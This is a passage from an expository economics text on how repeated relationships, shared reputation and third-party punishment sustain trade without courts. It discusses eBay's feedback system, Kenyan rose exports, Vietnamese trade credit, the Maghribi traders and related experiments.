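This conclusion depends on contractors carrying out their threats, even though a contractor neither gains nor loses by complaining once the client has refused to pay. Barron and Guo find similar results if the two sides bargain over the message or if contractors like to keep their word. Contractors who strictly prefer to tell the truth, including about their own shirking, would not extort clients.

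The remedy is to make a contractor's complaint more damaging if he has worked. Suppose an inspector confirms good work with a probability equal to the effort, and later contractors ignore any complaint without that confirmation. With δ = 2/3, contractors could reach the efficient effort of 1 if they made no threats. With threats and inspections, the best arrangement for the client has an effort of 1/2 and gives each contractor a net gain of 1/8. With δ = 1/3, this inspection supports no effort. Evidence about the client's payment usually doesn't help, because it can't show whether the contractor deserved the money.

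Lasting relationships offer more protection against extortion. A client who expects to work with the same person again can be better off refusing to pay for bad work, if refusing keeps their relationship on good terms. Ali and Miller's buyers and sellers have lasting relationships, so they may be less exposed to extortion than strangers on a website. Barron and Guo, for example, describe Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and then wrote scathing reviews of those who complained. Etsy forbids buyers to threaten bad reviews to get refunds or extra goods.

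### eBay's feedback

eBay used to let both parties to a sale rate each other publicly. Buyers usually paid before the seller shipped, so most of the opportunities to cheat were on the seller's side, but sellers could punish buyers who said so. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both parties left a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

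Such exchanges made up about 1% of the cases in which both parties left feedback. Retaliation may still have mattered, because buyers who feared it could stay silent or leave a good rating.

To test alternatives, Bolton and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a seller's good. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose a quality between 0 and 100%. Since buyers couldn't shirk, a seller who gave a buyer a bad rating could only be retaliating. Separate groups of students used three feedback systems:

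- **Open:** Both parties could rate each other and respond to the other's rating.
- **Blind:** Neither saw the other's rating before giving their own.
- **One-sided addition:** The open system remained, but buyers could also rate quality without the seller seeing the individual rating.

Under the open system, the traders achieved 47% of the possible gains. The one-sided addition raised efficiency by 27%. The blind system raised it by 16%, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. Blind ratings also made buyers leave feedback less often, after 68% of sales instead of about 80%. With the one-sided addition, the rate was almost unchanged at 77%.

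eBay added one-sided ratings in spring 2007. Buyers used them to say what they would not say openly. About 15% of those who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating still gave a positive public one. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who gave the lowest rating and also a negative public one.

In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative feedback. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, find that marketplace quality improved. They attribute 49–77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers behaving better. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, also find that buyers became more satisfied after ratings became less biased. But they find no increase in the number of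 sellers leaving, so they conclude that sellers chose to improve instead.

Ali and Miller cite eBay as an example of their result. They say both parties could shirk until PayPal made it possible to secure the buyer's payment, after which only sellers needed ratings. The evidence supports the practical advice better than the theory behind it. Buyers on eBay had kept quiet because they feared retaliation, whereas in the theory Bob keeps quiet to preserve Carol's trust. Also, about 65% of the traders in one of Bolton and colleagues' datasets had both bought and sold at least once. One-sided ratings have a drawback too, since some sellers complained that buyers used feedback to blackmail them.

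### Supplier councils and partial enforcement

A party that can shirk may want its partners to talk to one another about its conduct. Bernstein's *Beyond Relational Contracts* studies large manufacturers in the American Midwest, such as John Deere, and their parts suppliers. Their contracts specify in detail what the supplier must do, but they leave gaps. In an example Ali and Miller draw from her work, a supplier has no legal recourse if the manufacturer takes its innovation and invites other firms to bid for the production. One manufacturer set up a "Supplier Council" that encouraged its suppliers to talk to one another.

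Ali and Miller interpret this as trade in which the seller moves first and the council speeds up the spread of news. The manufacturer makes itself easier to punish, so suppliers can safely share more with it. In the four-trader example where sellers deliver first and only sellers pass on news about buyers, the limit rises from 0.75 to 0.93 if the sellers talk once a month instead of once a year.

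Suppliers' performance is less secure than this interpretation assumes. Bernstein finds that neither party expects a court to enforce these contracts, and that manufacturers know a lawsuit would not fully compensate them. Manufacturers rely instead on agreed penalties and their right to take their business elsewhere. If a supplier can still gain by shirking, it may also have a reason to hide what it knows about the manufacturer.

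When a court or payment service secures one side of a trade, it makes punishment by other traders more effective. In the four-trader example, an outsider who guarantees only the buyers' payments makes ostracism useful, just as having the buyers pay first does. The outsider only has to check whether the buyers have paid, which is often much easier than judging the quality of a delivery. Ali and Miller mention franchising as another case, because the law enforces detailed duties on the franchisee but few on the franchisor.

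### Enforcers who need a reason to punish

An outside enforcer may also shirk. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, study a group in which one member stops producing and specialises in punishing the others. Each of the k producers pays x to make a contribution worth f(x) to everyone else. If one fails to contribute, the enforcer can spend y to impose a loss of g(y). If the enforcer fails to punish, everybody stops contributing for good. The most that they can sustain in this way satisfies:

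- producer: x = g(y)
- enforcer: y = [δ/(1 − δ)]k·f(x)

Suppose three people have a discount factor of 1/4, a contribution of x is worth √x to each of the others, and each unit an enforcer spends on punishment lowers the offender's payoff by 1.5. If all three produce and rely on grim trigger, each can be induced to contribute 0.25. If one becomes the enforcer, the other two can each be induced to contribute 1, which is the efficient level. The enforcer has a strong incentive to punish because punishing lowers his payoff only once, while he continues to benefit from everyone's future contributions.

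If the other producer also punishes the offender by withholding a contribution for one period while the offender contributes as usual, the highest sustainable contribution in this example falls from 1 to 0.77. The enforcer loses that contribution too, so he is willing to spend less on punishment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the best arrangement uses only a single punishment by the enforcer if each unit he spends always lowers the offender's payoff by at least one unit. When punishment is less effective, the group should combine it with some withdrawal of cooperation, or with ostracism if it can exclude only the offender.

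In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model the producers must keep the enforcer honest, whereas in Ali and Miller's the buyers can report cheats without anyone having to discipline the buyers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave out the danger that an enforcer could use his power to rob the producers, demanding payment from people who had done nothing wrong, much as a buyer can with a false complaint.

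## Evidence from history, firms and experiments

The theory predicts that the future value of a relationship limits how much two traders exchange, and that punishment by third parties raises this limit. Studies of modern firms provide the best evidence on the first prediction. Evidence on the second, from surveys, medieval letters and laboratory experiments, is weaker, partly because a threat that deters cheating is rarely carried out and so leaves little record.

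### Roses from Kenya

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, tested the first prediction on Kenyan growers who sell roses directly to foreign wholesalers. Both sides can cheat. Because roses perish quickly, a buyer can refuse to pay and claim that they arrived in poor condition, which no court could verify. A grower can break a promise to a buyer and send the roses to the Dutch flower auctions instead, where prices rise sharply before Valentine's Day. Of 74 growers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and most of those contracts did not specify volumes, quality or delivery dates.

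Because auction prices are known, it is possible to calculate how much each side could gain by cheating. Let q be the size of an order, w the agreed price, and p the auction price. Let U and V be today's value of the relationship's future gains to the buyer and the grower. At the seasonal peak, when the grower has already produced the roses, the constraints are:

- buyer: wq ≤ U
- grower: (p − w)q ≤ V

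Adding them together gives:

pq ≤ U + V

The agreed price cancels out, as the bonus does in Levin's model of a firm and a worker.

For example, suppose a buyer orders 100,000 stems at an agreed price of 10 cents, and the auction price is 16 cents. The buyer could save €10,000 by not paying, and the grower could gain €6,000 by selling at auction, so the relationship must be worth at least €16,000 to the two of them together. If the auction price unexpectedly rises to 20 cents, a relationship worth exactly €16,000 can support an order of only 80,000 stems. When the limit binds, a 1% rise in the auction price should therefore reduce the order by about 1%.

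Macchiavello and Morjaria tested this prediction against customs records of every rose export from Kenya. For each relationship and season, they picked the week when the order was worth most at auction prices, because the temptation to cheat was greatest then. For about 40% of relationships, this was Valentine's week. Over three seasons, orders were 0.94% smaller for each 1% rise in the auction price. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.7%, but other versions of the calculation give similar figures, between 0.82% and 1.18%. Agreed prices showed no clear response.

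Relationships were also no more likely to end during weeks of high auction prices. If orders were fixed, high prices should have tempted more growers to break their promises. Growers and buyers seem to have adjusted the stakes instead, as partners do in Ali and Miller's model.

These results fit the theory but don't prove that fear of cheating limited the orders. A grower and buyer with an enforceable contract might also agree on smaller orders when the auction pays more. The choice of weeks could contribute too, because a week with a low auction price can be the most tempting one only if the order was unusually large. This would link low prices to large orders even if enforcement played no part. Macchiavello and Morjaria allow for differences between weeks of the season, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

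The same calculation gives a minimum value for each relationship. *The value of international business relationships*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that a relationship is "only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist". In the season before January 2008, the average relationship resisted a temptation worth 3.8 weeks of its sales. Cheating puts at risk only the extra gain from dealing directly. If this gain were 5% of sales, it would take about a year and a half of trade to add up to that amount.

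In Kenya, when the number of past shipments doubled, the estimated value of a relationship rose by about half. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, in which the two-party limit stays the same throughout the relationship. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this increase to buyers' uncertainty about which growers are reliable. Each successful delivery makes the buyer more confident, so the relationship becomes more valuable and can support larger orders. Ghosh and Ray's strangers, who start with small deals, behave similarly.

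### Deliveries during the violence of 2008

After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, ethnic violence broke out in some rose-growing regions but not in others. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing. Their sales at auction fell by about half, but their deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about a sixth, even though most direct buyers were paying less than the auctions. These growers therefore gave up immediate profit to keep their promises to direct buyers and protect those relationships.

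Growers delivered more reliably as the relationship aged, up to about 500 past shipments, and less reliably after that. Macchiavello and Morjaria had predicted this pattern from their model. Growers in the middle have the most to gain by proving themselves. A grower in a new relationship has little to lose, and one with a long record has already convinced the buyer, who won't think much worse of her after one missed delivery.

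This evidence doesn't show which threat keeps the traders honest. The model assumes the relationship ends for good after either side cheats, as under grim trigger, but the customs records don't show what traders would do then. Other punishments that leave a cheat with nothing, such as penance, imply the same limit. Of 94 relationships in the affected regions, 78 survived into the next season, compared with 87 of 95 elsewhere. So most buyers forgave any missed deliveries, but they knew the growers had a good excuse.

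The study also doesn't isolate bilateral enforcement. Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that Kenyan growers work close together and can easily warn one another about a buyer who doesn't pay, whereas the buyers are scattered across many countries. A buyer may therefore pay partly for fear of losing other suppliers.

### Trade credit in Vietnam

McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, looked for evidence of both predictions in a survey of 259 private manufacturers between 1995 and 1997. When they asked whether a court could enforce a contract with a customer, 91% of managers said no. Even so, across 224 customer relationships, manufacturers let customers pay an average of 38% of the bill after delivery.

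McMillan and Woodruff used this percentage to measure how far a manufacturer trusted a customer. Once the goods have arrived, only the customer can still cheat, by keeping them and not paying. Credit therefore involves one-sided moral hazard, in which word of mouth should work best. The table gives the main differences after controlling for the manufacturer's industry and location.

| Feature of the relationship | Difference in the share of the bill paid later |
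|---|---|
| The manufacturer's main competitor is within 1 km | 13 points lower |
| The two firms have traded for two years | 14 points higher |
| The manufacturer first heard of the customer from other businesses | 10 to 20 points higher |
| The manufacturer talks to the customer's other suppliers at least monthly | about 19 points higher |
| The manufacturer first heard of the customer from family | no clear difference |

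The first row concerns the value of the relationship. Customers who can easily switch to another supplier get less credit, as Ghosh and Ray's model predicts. Manufacturers' answers about their own suppliers support the same conclusion less clearly. Manufacturers who could replace a supplier within a day received 11 points less credit, but those who needed more than a week received no more than the rest.

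The third and fourth rows suggest that third parties matter too. But this may be because other firms tell a manufacturer which customers are honest, without any threat of collective punishment. McMillan and Woodruff tried to separate these explanations by looking at older relationships. Once a manufacturer has its own experience of a customer, information from others should matter less, but a threat of punishment should remain as effective as before.

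The estimates fit this idea. Visiting a customer before the first sale was associated with 10 points more credit after one year but only 1 point more after three. Hearing about the customer from other businesses was associated with 8 points more after one year and 13 after four. But the estimates are very uncertain, and over 90% of the relationships were at most four years old. These data can't rule out that the benefit of hearing about customers from other businesses also fades, but more slowly.

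McMillan and Woodruff acknowledge that cause and effect could also run the other way, since a manufacturer that has given a customer a lot of credit has more reason to ask other suppliers about that customer. Talking to the customer's other suppliers was associated with 31 points more credit among manufacturers with 50 or fewer workers, but there was no such link among larger ones. McMillan and Woodruff suggest that large firms rely less on the community because losing their business is a stronger threat.

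McMillan and Woodruff's interviews with managers for *Dispute Prevention without Courts in Vietnam* (1999) suggest that few firms practise grim trigger. They report that firms were often willing to renegotiate after a customer or supplier broke an agreement, and that the community imposed sanctions only occasionally. They conclude that retaliation was milder than in the standard theory and deterred cheating less. Firms made up for this by checking their trading partners carefully and taking extra precautions in risky deals.

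### Greif's account of the Maghribi traders

A famous historical case for multilateral enforcement comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean from the 10th to the 12th century. The economic historian Avner Greif made this case in articles from 1989 and 1993. The merchants often used agents abroad, who received their goods, paid customs and bribes, and decided when and at what price to sell. An agent could easily steal from a merchant who was hundreds of miles away. According to Greif, the merchants wrote to one another about agents' conduct, and none of them would employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

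Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates Greif's model. In each period a merchant can hire one agent at a wage W. An honest agent earns W, while one who cheats takes α and loses the job. An honest agent may also lose the job by bad luck, with probability τ. An honest agent who is looking for work finds it with probability h in each period. If an agent without work earns nothing, the values of having a job (E) and of looking for one (N) are:

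- E = W + δ[(1 − τ)E + τN]
- N = hE + (1 − h)δN

Here δ is the discount factor. If all merchants refuse to hire a cheat, cheating is worth only α, so an agent stays honest if E ≥ α. If only the victim refuses, the cheat can look for another job like anyone else, and the condition becomes E ≥ α + δN.

Suppose that δ = 0.9, τ = 0.2, h = 0.5 and α = 5. Before paying the wage, a merchant earns 6 from trading through an honest agent. He earns 3 without an agent, so he will pay a wage of at most 3.

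| Agent | Lowest wage that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|
| Only the victim would punish cheating | 3.20 |
| All merchants would punish cheating | 0.58 |
| All merchants punish cheating, and this agent has already cheated | 1.40 |

If only the victim punishes, merchants can't afford to hire agents, and this trade doesn't take place. Collective punishment makes it profitable.

The last row explains why other merchants would join the boycott. An honest agent who loses a job by bad luck soon finds another, but a known cheat doesn't. The cheat therefore has less to lose by cheating again and needs a higher wage to stay honest. Merchants save money by avoiding known cheats, even if they don't care about the victim.

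Only the agent can cheat in this model, because he holds the merchant's goods and can take his wage from them. According to Ali and Miller's results, this favours honest reporting. But the real traders often acted as unpaid agents for one another, in arrangements that historians call "formal friendships". A merchant who had heard that someone cheated might therefore have had a reason to hide it, like Ali and Miller's buyers who sometimes sell.

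### Compensation instead of exclusion

Harbord doubts that merchants could have known as much as Greif's model requires. A merchant could watch his own agents closely, but he couldn't see what other merchants' agents did. Suppose an agent cheats one merchant and nobody else knows. If finding a new agent costs anything, the victim does better to keep the old one, who will behave honestly from then on if he gets the usual wage. Agents would realise they could cheat without losing their jobs, and the system would collapse.

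According to Harbord, historical records suggest that the merchants shunned a cheat only until he had compensated the victim, and then dealt with him as before. The payment has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating but no larger than the value of future work. In the example, both limits are 4.42. The compensation gives the victim a reason to complain, as under the Law Merchant.

The prospect of compensation also tempts merchants to make false accusations. Harbord suggests that another Maghribi custom may have discouraged this. Anyone was free to cheat a merchant accused of cheating, so a merchant with a bad reputation had much to lose.

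If agents never cheat and nobody makes mistakes, permanent exclusion and compensation support the same amount of trade, so records of trade alone couldn't show which of them the merchants relied on. If merchants sometimes blame an honest agent for a loss, permanent exclusion supports less trade than compensation, and trade eventually collapses as more agents get a bad reputation. Compensation avoids this collapse. Mistaken blame must have been common, because a voyage from Egypt to Sicily could take between 13 and 50 days and goods were often damaged or stolen on the way (Hajikhameneh and Rubin, 2017, *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*).

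They also point out that reporting a cheating agent by letter took time and money but mostly benefited other merchants, because the writer was unlikely to deal with that agent again. Merchants were therefore tempted to leave reporting to others. Karen Clay found the same temptation among merchants in 19th-century Mexican California, but their continuing relationships with one another encouraged them to write truthfully.

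### Did the coalition exist?

In 2012, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition of Maghribi merchants existed. In their view, the traders relied on both reputation and lawsuits, much as European merchants did. Greif replied the same year that the legal cases they cited were unrepresentative and mostly concerned other matters, such as taxes and the winding up of partnerships. He maintained that courts had only a marginal role in disputes with agents abroad.

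A report that Harbord quotes gives Edwards and Ogilvie some support. In 1097 the trader Joseph Lebdi collected goods from other merchants to sell on his way to India, lost a great deal in a shipwreck and other misfortunes, and "faced many lawsuits on his return", which the writer calls natural. Merchants evidently did sometimes sue people who carried their goods. But one case can't show how common this was, or whether the same merchants would also have shunned a dishonest agent.

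Courts and collective punishment can work together, so evidence of lawsuits doesn't refute Greif's theory. Stronger support would come from letters in which merchants turned down a profitable deal because the agent had cheated somebody else. But measuring how much trade the threat of collective punishment made possible would require a comparison with similar merchants who couldn't make that threat. The balance between courts and collective punishment may also have changed over time. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2011) presents a model in which growth in the value of long-distance trade first strengthens community enforcement and later causes courts to replace it.

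### Shared reputations in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can control who learns about cheating. Hajikhameneh and Rubin had 576 people play a game based on the Maghribi traders' problem. Each investor played 12 rounds, each with a different agent. If the investor kept his money, he and the agent got 10 each. If he sent it, the agent could split the proceeds of 40 equally or keep them all.

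In some sessions, a random event could destroy the investor's share after the agent had decided to share, so an investor who got nothing couldn't tell whether the agent had cheated. He could then give the agent a bad reputation, which all later investors would see. Giving a bad reputation was free in half of the sessions and cost 5 in the others.

| Chance that the investor's share is lost | Investors who sent money (free / costly reports) | Agents who shared (free / costly reports) |
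|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% / 64% | 89% / 81% |
| 5% | 66% / 68% | 73% / 72% |
| 10% | 47% / 50% | 58% / 52% |
| 30% | 41% / 44% | 59% / 56% |

Trade remained common when reports were costly, even though a selfish investor would never pay to warn others about an agent he won't meet again. Some agents may have shared because they wanted to be fair, and others because they expected investors to punish them out of anger.

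Hajikhameneh and Rubin cite Ali and Miller's theorem on permanent ostracism as a reason to expect few reports. The theorem doesn't really apply to their game, because the investors can't cheat anyone.

With costly reports, a small risk of accidental loss barely changed average earnings, which were 16.3 per round with no accidents and 16.5 with a 5% chance of one. Investors were more willing to deal with agents who had a bad reputation when it might have been undeserved. With free reports, they sent money to such agents 14 percentage points more often at a 5% chance of loss than when there were no accidents. The computer never cleared an agent's record, but some investors forgave agents anyway. Trade fell sharply when the risk of loss was higher.

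Because all of these sessions allowed reports and none had lasting partners, they show how uncertainty and cost affect a shared reputation, but not how much a shared reputation increases trade. Hajikhameneh and Rubin mention earlier experiments that address this more directly. Alessandra Cassar and colleagues, and Rubin with Erik Kimbrough, found that information-sharing networks reduced cheating and increased the gains from trade.

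In 2004 Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels compared three laboratory markets. In one, strangers traded without knowing anything about each other. In another, strangers could see a seller's past conduct, much as on eBay. In the third, the same buyer and seller traded repeatedly. Feedback made trade among strangers considerably more efficient, but trade between lasting partners was more efficient still. A buyer who trusts an unknown seller produces information that mostly benefits other buyers, whereas a buyer with a lasting partner keeps the benefit.

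This comparison shows that shared reputation can partly replace lasting relationships. Ali and Miller instead ask how much shared reputation adds when traders already have lasting relationships. Both this experiment and Hajikhameneh and Rubin's also fixed the size of each trade, so people could trade more often but not in larger amounts. A direct test would keep the same partners together, let them choose the size of each deal, and vary only whether outsiders learn about cheating.

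### Gossip and revenge across cultures

Societies differ in how they punish cheats. Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, gives the examples of Pashtun tribes, whose moral code demands violent revenge for dishonesty, and Chinese clans, which excluded offenders collectively. He tries to explain such differences with a model in which one person offers another a reward for honesty. An honest partner gets r and a cheat gets 1, but a share g of the population hears about the cheating and refuses to deal with the cheat again. Without revenge, and if people expect everyone to behave morally towards everyone else, the smallest reward that keeps the partner honest is:

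r = (1 − β)/(1 − β(1 − g))

Here β is the discount factor from one period to the next. With β = 0.9, the reward must be 1 if nobody hears about cheating, which leaves nothing for the person who offers it. The required reward falls to 0.53 if a tenth of the population hears and to 0.18 if half does.

In this model, patience unexpectedly makes it less useful to spread news widely. With β = 0.99, a reward of 0.09 is enough even if only a tenth of the population hears the news, because patient people fear even small damage to their reputations. Otto therefore predicts that patient societies will rely less on gossip. He expects more gossip where people feel moral duties mainly towards their own group, and more revenge where a victim who doesn't retaliate loses honour.

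Otto tested these predictions on ethnographic records of 128 preindustrial societies and on surveys from 272 regions in 46 countries. He inferred some of the preindustrial societies' cultural traits from their folklore. Both sets of data support the predictions.

However, most of Otto's measures concern how people enforce social norms in general, and they don't include the amount of trade. They can help explain why one society gossips while another takes revenge, but not how much either practice raises the limit on exchange. He also assumes that everyone notices and distrusts people who fail to pass on news, which rules out the concealment that undermines permanent ostracism in Ali and Miller's model.
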